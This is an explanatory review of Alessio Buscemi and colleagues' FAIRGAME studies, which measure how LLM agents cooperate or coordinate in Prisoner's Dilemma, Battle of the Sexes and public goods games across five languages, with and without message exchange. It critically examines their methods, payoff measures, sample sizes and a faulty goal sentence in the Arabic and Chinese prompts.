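# Alessio Buscemi on language bias and communication between LLM agents

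## The FAIRGAME framework and its results when agents could not communicate

Alessio Buscemi is an AI engineer at the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology (LIST) who studies how AI systems behave towards one another. According to a speaker profile from a smart-cities conference, OASC's *Alessio Buscemi*, he worked on vehicle networks at the University of Luxembourg before joining LIST, where he has managed the Technical Sandbox, a testing environment for AI systems, since 2024. His regular co-authors on this subject are Daniele Proverbio of the University of Trento, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han of Teesside University, German Castignani of LIST and Pietro Liò of the University of Cambridge.

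The group studies agents that run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer a written prompt with more text. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent minimally, as anything that makes decisions from an understanding of its context. In the experiments, an LLM agent reads the rules of a simple game, the cost or reward of each outcome and the play so far, then picks one of two options. Its opponent is another agent running on the same model. The choices have no consequences outside the simulation.

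Games suit this purpose because game theory predicts what a player who cares only about the payoffs would do, and the payoffs are the same in every language. If two agents cooperate in English but betray each other in Vietnamese, the payoffs cannot explain the difference. It might come from the wording, from something the model learned about the language and its speakers, or from chance.

### How a game runs

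FAIRGAME (Framework for AI Agents Bias Recognition using Game Theory) is open-source software for running such games and recording the choices. Buscemi's research group at LIST developed it with help from Trento, Teesside and Cambridge, according to LIST's project page, *FAIRGAME*. LIST also presents it as a way for companies to test a chatbot before release, by running the chatbot against hundreds of simulated users and scoring how each conversation ends. The paper that introduced the software won one of three Outstanding Paper Awards at the 2025 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, according to Teesside University's *FAIRGAME* (2026).

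An experimenter supplies a configuration file and a set of prompt templates. The configuration file sets the payoffs, the number of rounds, whether the agents know that number, the models, the languages and each agent's personality. It also has a switch that lets the agents exchange messages, which the group left off at first and turned on in July 2025. The templates contain the wording of the prompts, with one template per language. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), who extended the software, say in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* that this separation lets one design run unchanged across models and languages.

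At the start of each round, the software fills in the template in the agent's language with the payoffs, the round number and the history of earlier rounds. It sends this prompt to the model and reduces the text reply to Option A or Option B. It does the same for the other agent, looks up the pair of choices in the payoff matrix, and adds the choices and payoffs to the history that both agents will read in the next round. A repeated game has ten rounds.

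For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prompt describes a criminal interrogation. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) reused the group's templates and described their contents in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. The templates contain the four possible outcomes as penalties, the neutral labels "Option A" and "Option B", the game history, and an instruction to keep one's total penalty as low as possible. Another line gives the agent a personality, in English "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The agent is never told its opponent's personality and can only guess at it from round 2 onwards, once it has seen a move. In the 2026 runs, if the software could not interpret a reply, it made up to two more attempts and recorded Option A if those also failed.

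Buscemi and colleagues wrote each template in English, ran it through an automatic translator and had a native speaker edit the result. This procedure is more careful than those used in many multilingual tests, but Han and colleagues later found a goal sentence in the Arabic and Chinese versions that does not fit the penalties.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. Option A is defection here and Option B is cooperation. The numbers are penalties, so lower is better, and each cell gives agent 1's penalty and then agent 2's. This is the version that the authors call conventional:

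| | Agent 2: Option A | Agent 2: Option B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: Option A** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **Agent 1: Option B** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

If agent 2 defects, agent 1 receives a penalty of 6 for defecting or 10 for cooperating. If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 receives no penalty for defecting and a penalty of 2 for cooperating. Defecting (option A) gives agent 1 the lower penalty in both cases, and because the game is symmetric, the same holds for agent 2. If both agents follow this reasoning, each receives a penalty of 6, when each could have received 2 if both had cooperated.

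The group also ran a harsh and a mild variant. Both raise the penalty for mutual defection to 8 each. The harsh variant also raises the penalty for mutual cooperation to 5 each, while the mild one leaves it at 2. A lone defector still gets a penalty of 0 and its victim 10, so defection still dominates. The benefit of mutual cooperation over mutual defection is 4 points per agent in the conventional variant, 3 in the harsh one and 6 in the mild one. The harsh variant also makes betrayal more tempting, since defecting against a cooperator reduces the defector's penalty by 5 points there and by only 2 in the other variants.

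Repeating the game complicates the prediction. If both agents know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, because the other cannot retaliate afterwards. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. If the agents do not know when the game will end, this argument has no known last round to start from, and the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation. The experiments covered both situations.

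As a measure of cooperation, Buscemi and his co-authors add the two agents' penalties together and treat a lower total as a sign of more cooperation. Per round, the possible totals are:

| Joint penalty per round | Conventional | Harsh | Mild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| One defects | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Both defect | 12 | 16 | 16 |

The measure works tolerably well in the conventional and mild variants, where each extra defection raises the total, but even there different rates of cooperation can produce the same total. In the conventional game, an average of 10 per round could come from one agent exploiting the other in every round, in which case half of all choices were cooperative. It could also come from both agents cooperating in a quarter of the rounds and both defecting in the rest, in which case only a quarter of all choices were cooperative.

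The problem is worse in the harsh variant. The pair's joint penalty is 100 points after ten rounds in which both agents cooperate, and also after ten rounds in which a selfish agent takes advantage of a cooperative one. These are opposite results for anyone concerned with fairness between agents, but the difference appears only in the individual penalties (50 each in the first case, 0 and 100 in the second). The group's main charts use totals pooled across the three variants, so they have some of the same ambiguity.

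### The Battle of the Sexes

The group's other game is about coordination. Both players gain only if they choose the same option, but they prefer different ones. The numbers are now rewards, so higher is better:

| | Agent 2: Option A | Agent 2: Option B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: Option A** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1: Option B** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Each agent does best by choosing the same option as the other, so neither option dominates. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing its choice alone. Each match gives the pair a total of 17 points, but it is hard for the agents to settle on one without talking.

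In a third equilibrium, both agents choose at random. If agent 1 chooses Option A with probability p, agent 2 expects 7p points from choosing A and 10(1 − p) from choosing B. Agent 2 is indifferent when these are equal, which gives p = 10/17. By the same reasoning, agent 2 chooses A with probability 7/17, so each agent chooses its own preferred option with probability 10/17. The chance that they match is (10/17 × 7/17) + (7/17 × 10/17) = 140/289, or about 48%, and together they earn about 8.2 points per round on average.

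That figure is a useful baseline for the experiments. Over ten rounds, a pair that always matches earns 170 points, while a pair in the mixed equilibrium earns about 82, slightly less than two agents tossing fair coins would. Two agents never match, and so earn nothing, if each always insists on its own favourite or each always gives way to the other. Telling agents to cooperate is therefore not enough, because they also need a shared expectation about who will yield. In a repeated game, they can form one from earlier rounds. Agents who happen to match can keep making the same choices, or they can take turns getting their favourite and earn an average of 8.5 points each per round.

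### The silent experiment of February 2025

Between 10 and 15 February 2025, the group ran both games without communication between the agents. It used four models that were widely available at the time: GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, Llama 3.1 405B from Meta and Mistral Large from Mistral AI. The group's list of settings gives the OpenAI model's identifier as "gpt-4", OpenAI's name for an older model, so the group may have tested that one instead. Newer systems have long since replaced all four, and the results describe that generation of models.

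The agents played in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese. Pairs consisted of two cooperative agents, two selfish ones or one of each, and some pairs knew that the game would last ten rounds while others did not. The reported total is 72,000 decisions, from 18 configurations per model and language, each repeated ten times. Three variants of the Prisoner's Dilemma, three pairings and two states of knowledge make 18 configurations, so the total seems to leave out the Battle of the Sexes.

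In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents mostly defected, as theory predicts, but how much varied with the language. Penalties were generally lower in English, most clearly for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the agents did not know the number of rounds. In French and Arabic, the results varied more and penalties were often high. In Chinese and Vietnamese, penalties stayed high, particularly for Mistral Large.

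Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models cooperate more consistently in English because it dominates their training data, and that they may have trouble interpreting the game in other languages. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The penalties would be the same whether a model misinterpreted the rules in Arabic or interpreted them correctly and defected.

The agents responded to both the penalties and the personalities given in their prompts. Every model defected more in the harsh variant of the game and less in the mild one. In mixed pairs, the selfish agent exploited the cooperative one, and pairs of selfish agents ended with high penalties that varied little from run to run. More surprisingly, penalties were lower when the agents knew how many rounds they would play, especially if at least one of them was cooperative. The FAIRGAME paper attributes this to planning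 with the end in mind, but the standard argument is that players who reason backwards from a known last round will defect, so the models were not reasoning backwards from round 10.

Play also changed within games, and differently for each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B defected less as the rounds went by. GPT-4o became more cooperative in the harsh variant and more selfish in the other two, which is hard to explain with any simple account of the incentives. Mistral Large held steady except in the mild variant, where its cooperation rose markedly. Its results also varied the most between repetitions of the same game, even though it ran at the lowest temperature of the four models (the setting that controls how random a model's replies are). This variation matters when comparing languages, because a model that plays the same English game differently from one run to the next will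 also show some difference between English and French by chance.

The Battle of the Sexes produced a different ranking of languages. Agents coordinated best in French with all four models, although French had been one of the more erratic languages in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Neither game alone therefore shows that models are "more cooperative" in a given language. Cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma means accepting a risk for the common good, whereas coordinating in the Battle of the Sexes requires an agent to guess what the other will do.

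Coordination improved over the ten rounds for every model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's agents were fairly well aligned from the first round and close to perfect by the last. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large tended to open with opposite choices. By the end, GPT-4o reached moderate coordination, Mistral Large still failed to coordinate fairly often, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. The selfish instruction sharply reduced coordination, as one would expect if each agent held out for its own preferred option.

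### A test with a disguised story

An LLM has probably been trained on thousands of discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, one of the most written-about games in the social sciences. Its cooperative play could therefore reflect either a general inclination or recall of what people write about this particular game. Buscemi and his co-authors first asked the models about classic games, and the models could describe the rules, the best strategies and the usual commentary on selfish and cooperative behaviour.

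Buscemi and his co-authors then rewrote the dilemma as a story in which survivors of a plane crash on an uninhabited island decide whether to join a collective hunt. The prompt described the consequences in words instead of numbers, for example that a failure to cooperate leads to starvation. They reported that cooperation stayed high, but when they asked the models directly, the models correctly identified the story as a disguised Prisoner's Dilemma. They acknowledge that the test therefore could not show whether the models cooperated because they were inclined to or because they recognized the game.

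There are two further reasons for caution. The paper describes the cooperation in the island story as in line with the main experiment, but it also reports that agents mostly defected in that experiment, and it is not obvious how both can be true. The new story may also have changed the game itself. If failing to cooperate means starving, defection no longer looks like the better choice whatever the other survivor does, and an agent that joins the hunt may just be following its own interest.

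## What changed when the agents could exchange messages

In July 2025, Buscemi and colleagues turned on FAIRGAME's message setting and ran the two games again to see whether exchanging messages would reduce, increase or not change the differences between languages. They presented the results that December at MIWAI 2025, an AI conference in Ho Chi Minh City.

### The July 2025 design

The models were GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Newer systems have since replaced both. Buscemi and his co-authors again list "gpt-4" as the API name of the OpenAI model, so they may have tested the older model here too. They kept English, Arabic and Vietnamese and dropped French and Chinese. The payoffs and personality instructions stayed the same, but half the games now lasted one round instead of ten.

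The agents knew the number of rounds in half of the games, including half of the one-shot games. In the other one-shot games, they did not know that the first round was also the last, so they had the same reasons to build trust as at the start of a long game.

The authors ran every combination of settings ten times. For the Prisoner's Dilemma this gives:

2 models × 3 languages × 2 game lengths × 2 states of knowledge × 3 personality pairings × 3 payoff variants × 2 message conditions × 10 runs = 4,320 games

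The Battle of the Sexes has one set of payoffs instead of three, so the same multiplication gives 1,440 games. The paper gives 1,420, which is evidently an error, because its totals of 15,840 decisions and 7,920 messages both require 1,440.

In the message condition, each agent writes one message before every choice, with the rules, the history and all earlier messages in its prompt. The software then adds the new messages to the prompt for the choice itself. Buscemi and colleagues do not specify whether the agents write at the same time or in turn, and LIST's published algorithm for FAIRGAME omits the message step. The order could matter a good deal, because an agent that writes second can accept its opponent's proposal, while agents that write at the same time may make incompatible proposals.

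The message condition also changes two things at once. Each agent receives information from its opponent and writes several hundred characters about the game before it decides. The writing alone could matter, because language models often choose differently when they first reason in writing. Extra games in which the agents wrote messages that nobody received could have separated the two effects.

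### What theory and human experiments predict

Economists call messages of this kind cheap talk. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, describes it as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject two assumptions economists have sometimes made about it: that it generally leads to efficient outcomes, and that nobody should ever believe it.

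In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate carries little information, because honest and dishonest agents both have reason to make it. Suppose that agent 1 makes this promise in the conventional variant, and that agent 2 will cooperate only if it believes the promise. Agent 2's trust reduces agent 1's penalty from 10 to 2 if agent 1 keeps its word, and from 6 to 0 if agent 1 defects. Even if agent 2 believes the promise, defection is still its dominant strategy.

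Messages have somewhat more scope to affect play in this experiment. In a repeated game of unknown length, agents can use them to agree to cooperate and to threaten retaliation. A message may also reveal an agent's personality instruction before the first choice.

Talk should help in the Battle of the Sexes. If agent 1 announces Option A and agent 2 believes it, agent 2 does best to choose A too (7 points instead of 0), and agent 1 then does best to choose A as announced. The economist Gary Charness notes that a signal from one player should easily settle the game, with the outcome depending on which player sends it.

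When both players speak, each may announce its own favourite. Farrell shows that cheap talk then brings partial coordination but cannot make it complete. FAIRGAME's payoffs give a rough estimate of the benefit if both agents announce an option at the same time, follow the announcements when they match, and otherwise play the mixed equilibrium, which is worth 70/17, or about 4.1 points, to each. If each agent announces its own favourite with probability q, doing so earns it about 4.1q + 10(1 − q) points on average, and announcing the other agent's favourite earns it 7q + 4.1(1 − q). The two are equal when q = 100/149, or about 67%, and the announcements then match 44% of the time. Including chance matches when the announcements differ, the agents coordinate about 71% of the time, compared with 48% in the mixed equilibrium without talk.

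Experiments with people had similar results. In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (1989), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues had people play a one-shot version in which a message could indicate the action a player planned to take. Communication significantly increased how often the players reached an equilibrium, and it worked best when only one player sent messages. When both did, there was more conflict, but even a single round of two-way messages overcame some of the coordination problems, and three rounds did better. The single two-way round is closest to what the LLM agents had in their one-shot games.

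### Messages in the Prisoner's Dilemma

When the agents could exchange messages, Llama 4 Maverick's penalties fell in English and Arabic and rose in Vietnamese, although they were still lowest on average in Vietnamese. GPT-4o's penalties rose slightly in all three languages. The two versions of the paper differ on whether Llama improved consistently in English or in Arabic. According to the revised version of November 2025, the improvement was consistent in Arabic, while in English it was larger but appeared in most experiments rather than all.

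Buscemi and colleagues conclude that communication fosters cooperation and improves outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The results fit this conclusion in two of the six combinations of model and language. In the other four, penalties rose, though only slightly for GPT-4o.

At least for Llama, the paper's round-by-round chart of choices supports the conclusion better than the penalty totals, which are ambiguous. Llama agents defected more after the first round when they couldn't exchange messages, but kept cooperating through the game when they could. However, the chart pools the three languages, so gains in English and Arabic may hide a loss in Vietnamese. GPT-4o agents defected more as the rounds went by, and messages made less difference to them.

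The authors also wanted to learn whether messages amplify the effects of language, and in their abstract they say that communication plays a role in "reinforcing biases". To show this, they would need to compare the gap between two languages with and without messages, then test whether the change is larger than chance would produce. They report no such test. The scoring system that LIST published with FAIRGAME already includes a suitable measure, cross-language inconsistency, which captures how much a model's average results vary between languages. Calculating it separately with and without messages would have partly answered the question.

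The results described for Llama suggest that messages reduced language bias rather than amplifying it. Messages raised Llama's penalties in Vietnamese, where they were lowest, and reduced them in the other two languages. Vietnamese remained lowest, so the average gap between it and the other languages must have narrowed. GPT-4o's penalties moved slightly in the same direction in all three languages, which gives no sign that the differences between languages grew or shrank.

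One finding does fit the idea of amplification. Pairs with a selfish agent tended to receive higher penalties, especially in English and Vietnamese when the agents could talk, while in Arabic the penalties hardly varied with the pairing. Messages may have strengthened the effect of the personality instruction in some languages but not others, though the authors did not test this either.

Messages looked more helpful in a later experiment with GPT-4o, though only in English. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) counted cooperative choices instead of adding up penalties. They compared silent agents with agents that exchanged English messages, among other conditions, and always told the agents how many rounds they would play. Each agent received a penalty of 1 if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 0 and the other received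 5. For each pairing and condition, they ran 50 one-shot games and 20 ten-round games, and for the longer games they reported cooperation in the final round.

Pairs of selfish agents cooperated more when they could exchange messages, in both one-shot and repeated games. Pairs of cooperative agents cooperated fully at the end of the repeated games with or without messages. In mixed pairs, messages lowered cooperation in one-shot games but raised it in the last round of repeated games.

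The drop in cooperation among mixed pairs in one-shot games may not be a bad result. Without messages, a cooperative agent in a one-shot game cannot know that its opponent is selfish. If the opponent's message reveals this, the cooperative agent may defect to protect itself, which lowers average cooperation but also reduces exploitation. This explanation is a guess, because the published averages do not show which of the two agents changed its choice.

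The higher cooperation in the final round is harder to explain with standard theory, since the agents knew it was the last. It also seems to conflict with the July 2025 result, in which messages slightly raised GPT-4o's penalties in English. Both results may still be right, since the payoffs differed and a pair can cooperate more in round 10 without a lower penalty over the whole game.

### Messages in the Battle of the Sexes

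Messages made coordination worse overall in the Battle of the Sexes, where theory and the human evidence suggest they should help most. Without messages, GPT-4o's agents went from almost complete misalignment to moderate coordination, as in February. With messages, they improved only slightly and coordinated less overall. Llama's agents improved modestly over the game without messages, but became slightly less coordinated when they could exchange them.

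By language, Buscemi and colleagues describe only Llama's results in detail. Its agents earned as much or more with messages in Vietnamese, but in English and Arabic they often did slightly better in silence, especially in one-shot games. Alongside the Prisoner's Dilemma, this makes an odd pattern:

| Llama 4 Maverick with messages | Prisoner's Dilemma | Battle of the Sexes |
|---|---|---|
| English | Lower penalties in most experiments (better) | Often slightly lower rewards (worse) |
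| Arabic | Lower penalties (better) | Often slightly lower rewards (worse) |
| Vietnamese | Higher penalties (worse) | Equal or higher rewards (same or better) |

In each language, messages tended to help in one game but not the other, so it is hard to argue that Llama simply communicates badly in Vietnamese or well in English.

One possible explanation is that messages made Llama's agents more accommodating in English and Arabic and less so in Vietnamese. An accommodating agent cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but two accommodating agents in the Battle of the Sexes may each choose the other's favourite and earn nothing. The published charts cannot confirm this, because they show only whether the choices matched. The recorded choices could confirm it, because they would show whether mismatched agents had both insisted on their own favourite (agent 1 chose A and agent 2 chose B) or both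 given way (agent 1 chose B and agent 2 chose A).

The pattern may also be partly due to chance. Each average by language comes from ten games, compared with 30 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the confidence intervals are wide. The authors say they limited the number of runs because of the computing cost, and that the results are unstable. Their round-by-round comparison is more reliable because it pools 180 repeated games for each model and message condition.

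The result is more surprising in one-shot games than in repeated ones. In a repeated game, agents can coordinate without messages by looking at earlier rounds, so messages can add less, although this would explain a small benefit better than a loss. One-shot games have no earlier rounds, and Llama's results in those games in English and Arabic conflict with what Cooper and colleagues found with people.

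The two experiments differ in ways that could matter. In the human experiment, a message indicated a planned action, whereas the LLM agents wrote free text, in which a clear announcement can get lost among offers and courtesies. The agents in each pair were also copies of one model with nearly identical prompts, and copies that reason alike will tend to both insist or both give way. Two-thirds of the pairs included an agent instructed to be selfish, and these pairs earned less.

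### What the agents wrote

Buscemi and colleagues analysed the messages mainly by length. Llama wrote more than GPT-4o in every setting, and both models wrote longer messages in repeated games than in one-shot games. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with an unknown number of rounds, for example, Llama's English messages averaged 651 characters and GPT-4o's 521. In the one-shot version, the averages were 341 and 274.

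Vietnamese messages were usually the longest. The authors write that they were "consistently" so, but Llama wrote its longest one-shot messages in English in three of the four comparisons. Character counts are also a poor way to compare strategy across scripts. Arabic writing normally leaves out short vowels, as the authors point out, so the same sentence takes fewer characters. A Vietnamese vowel with two accent marks can count as one character or as three, depending on how the software stores it.

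Comparisons within one language avoid this problem. When the agents knew the number of rounds, Llama's messages in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma grew from 562 to 597 characters in Arabic, while GPT-4o's shrank from 418 to 380. Buscemi and his co-authors take this as a sign that Llama plans ahead and that GPT-4o turns to more direct strategies. The message lengths are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it, and Llama's Vietnamese messages became slightly shorter.

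Buscemi and colleagues also argue that cooperative pairs communicate more richly, perhaps to build trust. This holds for Llama, whose messages in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma averaged 670 characters in cooperative pairs and 627 in selfish ones. They write that GPT-4o shows the same pattern less strongly, but by their own figures its cooperative pairs wrote the shortest messages in repeated games, at 454 characters, against 503 for selfish pairs and 513 for mixed ones. GPT-4o's cooperative pairs wrote more than its selfish pairs only in one-shot games (296 characters against 203).

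Buscemi and his co-authors also listed the words the agents used often in their messages. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these included the words for "penalty" in all three languages, along with "trust" in English, "cooperation" in Arabic and "together" in Vietnamese. In the Battle of the Sexes, "reward" was common in Arabic and Vietnamese, and "preference" and "appreciate" in English. Buscemi and his co-authors interpret this as a human-like sensitivity to context. Some of it may be repetition, since the prompt for the Prisoner's Dilemma already describes the outcomes as penalties. "Trust" and "together" are more interesting, but they don't show that an agent intends to cooperate, because an agent about to defect has as much reason to use them.

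Finding out whether the agents meant what they wrote would require comparing each announced choice with the choice that followed. This would show whether cooperation failed because agents broke their promises or because they never made any, and whether broken promises were more common in one language than another. Buscemi and colleagues leave closer study of the messages' meaning to future work.

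## Whether the language differences hold up in later studies

The experiments of February and July 2025 used few games per language, so chance could explain some of the differences between languages. Buscemi later co-authored two studies that ran FAIRGAME again without messages. One added a three-player game, and the other used five newer models and many more games. Taken together, their results suggest that chance is unlikely to explain the differences, but the language with the most cooperation changes from model to model.

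### A three-player game in English and Vietnamese

In December 2025, Huynh and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, all since replaced by newer models. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of cooperative agents running on GPT-4o or Mistral Large mostly defected when the prompt was in Vietnamese.

The new game was a public goods game. In each of ten rounds, three agents decide separately whether to put 10 points into a shared pool or keep them. The software multiplies the pool by a factor r and divides it equally among all three, including any who kept their points. Each agent's payoff for the round is:

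payoff = r × (total contributions) ÷ 3 − own contribution

The authors set r at 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9. An agent that contributes 10 points gets back only 10r/3 of them, which is 3.7, 6.7 or 9.7 points. An agent therefore always loses points by contributing, whatever the others do. But if all three contribute, each gains 1, 10 or 19 points, and if nobody does, each gains nothing. The conflict is the same as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a larger group, and it becomes milder as r rises.

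All three models contributed more when r was higher, as theory suggests. Between 40% and 60% of agents contributed at the start, and the rate then fell, more steeply in Vietnamese than in English. Among agents with the cooperative instruction, the gap between the languages reached 29 percentage points. GPT-4o varied most by language. Mistral Large contributed at almost the same rate in both languages, so the paper's conclusion that agents cooperated substantially more in English "across all models" is too broad.

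Agents instructed to be selfish contributed about 2% of the time or less in both languages, so the gap came from the cooperative ones. Perhaps the Vietnamese word for "cooperative" had a weaker effect on the models. However, selfish agents contributed so rarely that a gap could hardly have appeared among them.

The samples were also small. The authors planned ten runs of each configuration, but their chart of contributions by round averages eight runs for Claude 3.5 Haiku and six for GPT-4o, which had the fewest runs and the widest gap.

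### Two opposite accounts of the agents' strategies

Huynh and colleagues also tried to identify the strategy behind each agent's choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They trained a classifier on artificial games between players who followed one of four known strategies, then applied it to recorded games between LLM agents. The four strategies were always cooperating, always defecting, tit-for-tat, and win-stay-lose-shift. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. A win-stay-lose-shift player repeats a choice that turned out well and otherwise switches.

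The main text and the appendix disagree about nearly every language:

| Most common in | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Arabic, then Vietnamese | English |
| Always cooperate | French and Chinese | Vietnamese |
| Tit-for-tat | French | Chinese |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | English and Chinese | French |

Part of the disagreement may come from how the strategies were labelled. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit three of the four strategies equally well. The main text counts every strategy that fits, while the authors say the appendix uses only the classifier's best guess. Labelling is a poor explanation for the reversal on constant defection, though, because the other three strategies all start with cooperation.

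The labels are weak evidence. When Han and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with newer models, about 95% of the games they labelled tit-for-tat and 97% of those labelled win-stay-lose-shift did not exactly match any of the four strategies.

### Five newer models and ten payoff scales

Han and colleagues ran 10,000 silent games of the Prisoner's Dilemma for a paper that the journal *Interface Focus* has accepted. They assembled the data in August and September 2026, using Grok 4.20, Qwen3 235B and three small, cheap models: Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano. The results for these three may not apply to their makers' strongest models. The agents played in the five languages of the February 2025 experiment and knew that each game would last ten rounds.

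The study focused mainly on the size of the penalties. All four penalties of the conventional variant were multiplied by the same number, from 0.01 up to 1,000. In theory this should change nothing, just as quoting a price in cents instead of euros doesn't change the price. At a scale of 100, an agent facing a defector receives a penalty of 600 for defecting and 1,000 for cooperating, while an agent facing a cooperator receives 0 for defecting and 200 for cooperating. Defection still gives the lower penalty in both cases, and both agents still do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

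The prediction holds only for an agent whose choices depend solely on the penalties, as the paper notes. The crime story and the personality instruction stay the same at every scale and might affect the agent's choices more when the penalties are tiny.

All five models changed their play with the scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed least, cooperating in 37% to 45% of its choices. Grok 4.20 changed most, from 27% at the smallest scale to 91% at twice the original penalties. Averaging the published rates over the ten scales gives the following percentages of cooperative choices by language:

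| Model | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 43 | 24 | 57 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80 | 66 | 57 | 55 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 71 | 73 | 76 | 71 | 84 |
| Qwen3 235B | 46 | 37 | 47 | 46 | 42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 80 | 84 | 60 | 59 |

Each figure comes from 400 games, and several of the gaps are too large and regular to be chance. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated less in Vietnamese than in English at all ten scales.

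However, the gaps point in different directions. In the study's breakdown of the variation between conditions, the model accounts for 45%, language on its own for 1.5%, and the combination of model and language for another 17%. Language therefore makes a good deal of difference to how a particular model plays, but knowing the language barely helps predict how models in general will play.

The ranking of languages can change even within one model when the penalties are rescaled. At the smallest scale, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated in 75% of its choices in French and 45% in English. With the original penalties, it cooperated in 55% of its choices in French and 86% in English. An experiment at one scale could therefore have found either language more cooperative, depending on the scale, and all the FAIRGAME experiments before December 2025 used only one.

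### A fault in the Arabic and Chinese prompts

Han and colleagues disclose a fault in FAIRGAME's Arabic and Chinese templates that makes the figures for those languages hard to interpret. Both templates describe the four outcomes as penalties but instruct the agent to maximise a reward. Han and colleagues kept the fault so that their prompts would match the published ones.

The contradiction matters because the better choice depends on which part of the prompt the agent follows. These are the numbers for one agent in the conventional variant:

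| | Other agent: Option A | Other agent: Option B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent chooses Option A** | 6 | 0 |
| **Agent chooses Option B** | 10 | 2 |

If the numbers are penalties, Option A is better in both columns, as usual. If they are rewards, Option B is better in both (10 instead of 6, and 2 instead of 0). The software records Option B as cooperation either way, so a purely selfish agent that follows the goal sentence literally will look perfectly cooperative.

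The fault can also lower the recorded cooperation rate. If an agent reads the numbers as rewards, they form another Prisoner's Dilemma with the two options swapped, since each agent earns 6 if both choose Option A and only 2 if both choose Option B. An agent seeking the best joint result would choose Option A, and the software would record a defection.

So the fault might explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 appears most cooperative in Chinese and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in Arabic. It might equally explain why GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20 appear least cooperative in those two languages. The models may also have ignored the stray sentence, in which case the fault explains none of these results. It is impossible to tell from the published averages which explanation is right, and Han and colleagues decline to attribute differences in the level of cooperation to language alone.

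Han and colleagues checked that their templates were identical to FAIRGAME's published files, but they do not say when the faulty sentence entered those files. The July 2025 paper by Buscemi and colleagues does not print its templates, so it is unclear whether its Arabic prompt had the same fault. If it did, the lower penalties of Llama 4 Maverick's agents when they exchanged messages in Arabic may not be a sign of cooperation.

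### Which language looked most cooperative

The table below compares these results with those of the silent games that LIST and its partners ran in February 2025. It leaves out the disputed strategy labels and the July 2025 results for GPT-4o and for the Battle of the Sexes, for which the authors did not describe a ranking of languages.

| Study | Game | Model | Most cooperative or best coordinated |
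|---|---|---|---|
| LIST, February 2025 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Four models, most clearly GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | English, in general |
| LIST, February 2025 | Battle of the Sexes | All four models | French |
| Buscemi and colleagues, July 2025 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Llama 4 Maverick | Vietnamese |
| Huynh and colleagues, 2025 | Public goods game | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku | English |
| Huynh and colleagues, 2025 | Public goods game | Mistral Large | Almost no difference |
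| Han and colleagues, 2026 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Chinese (faulty prompt) |
| Han and colleagues, 2026 | Prisoner's Dilemma | GPT-5.4 Nano | English |
| Han and colleagues, 2026 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Arabic (faulty prompt) |
| Han and colleagues, 2026 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Qwen3 235B | Vietnamese, Chinese and English nearly tied |
| Han and colleagues, 2026 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Grok 4.20 | Vietnamese |

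English and Vietnamese make the cleanest comparison, because neither template has the known fault and most of the studies used both. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cooperated more in English than in Vietnamese in February 2025, in the public goods game, and in 2026, when the gap was 23 points for GPT-5.4 Nano and about 17 for Claude Haiku 4.5. This is the most consistent pattern in the group's work, but it doesn't hold for LLMs in general, since Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.20 cooperated more in Vietnamese.

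All these studies share software and at least one author, and the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments use related templates. Buscemi also co-authored three of the four works that Han and colleagues cite for the effect of language on strategic play.

*The Language of Bargaining* (2026) offers some independent support for the general claim that language can change play even when the incentives stay the same. It compares negotiations between LLMs in English and several Indic languages. In a resource-exchange game, the models traded significantly more in every Indic language than in English, while payoffs remained balanced between the players. The differences between languages persisted across models. However, trading more is not the same as cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

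### Translation, comprehension or culture

A language difference could have at least three causes. The translated prompt may differ in meaning from the original. The model may understand the task less well in one language. Or the language may lead the model to follow habits and norms it learned from texts written in that language. An editor can quickly correct a bad translation, but the other two causes lie in the model.

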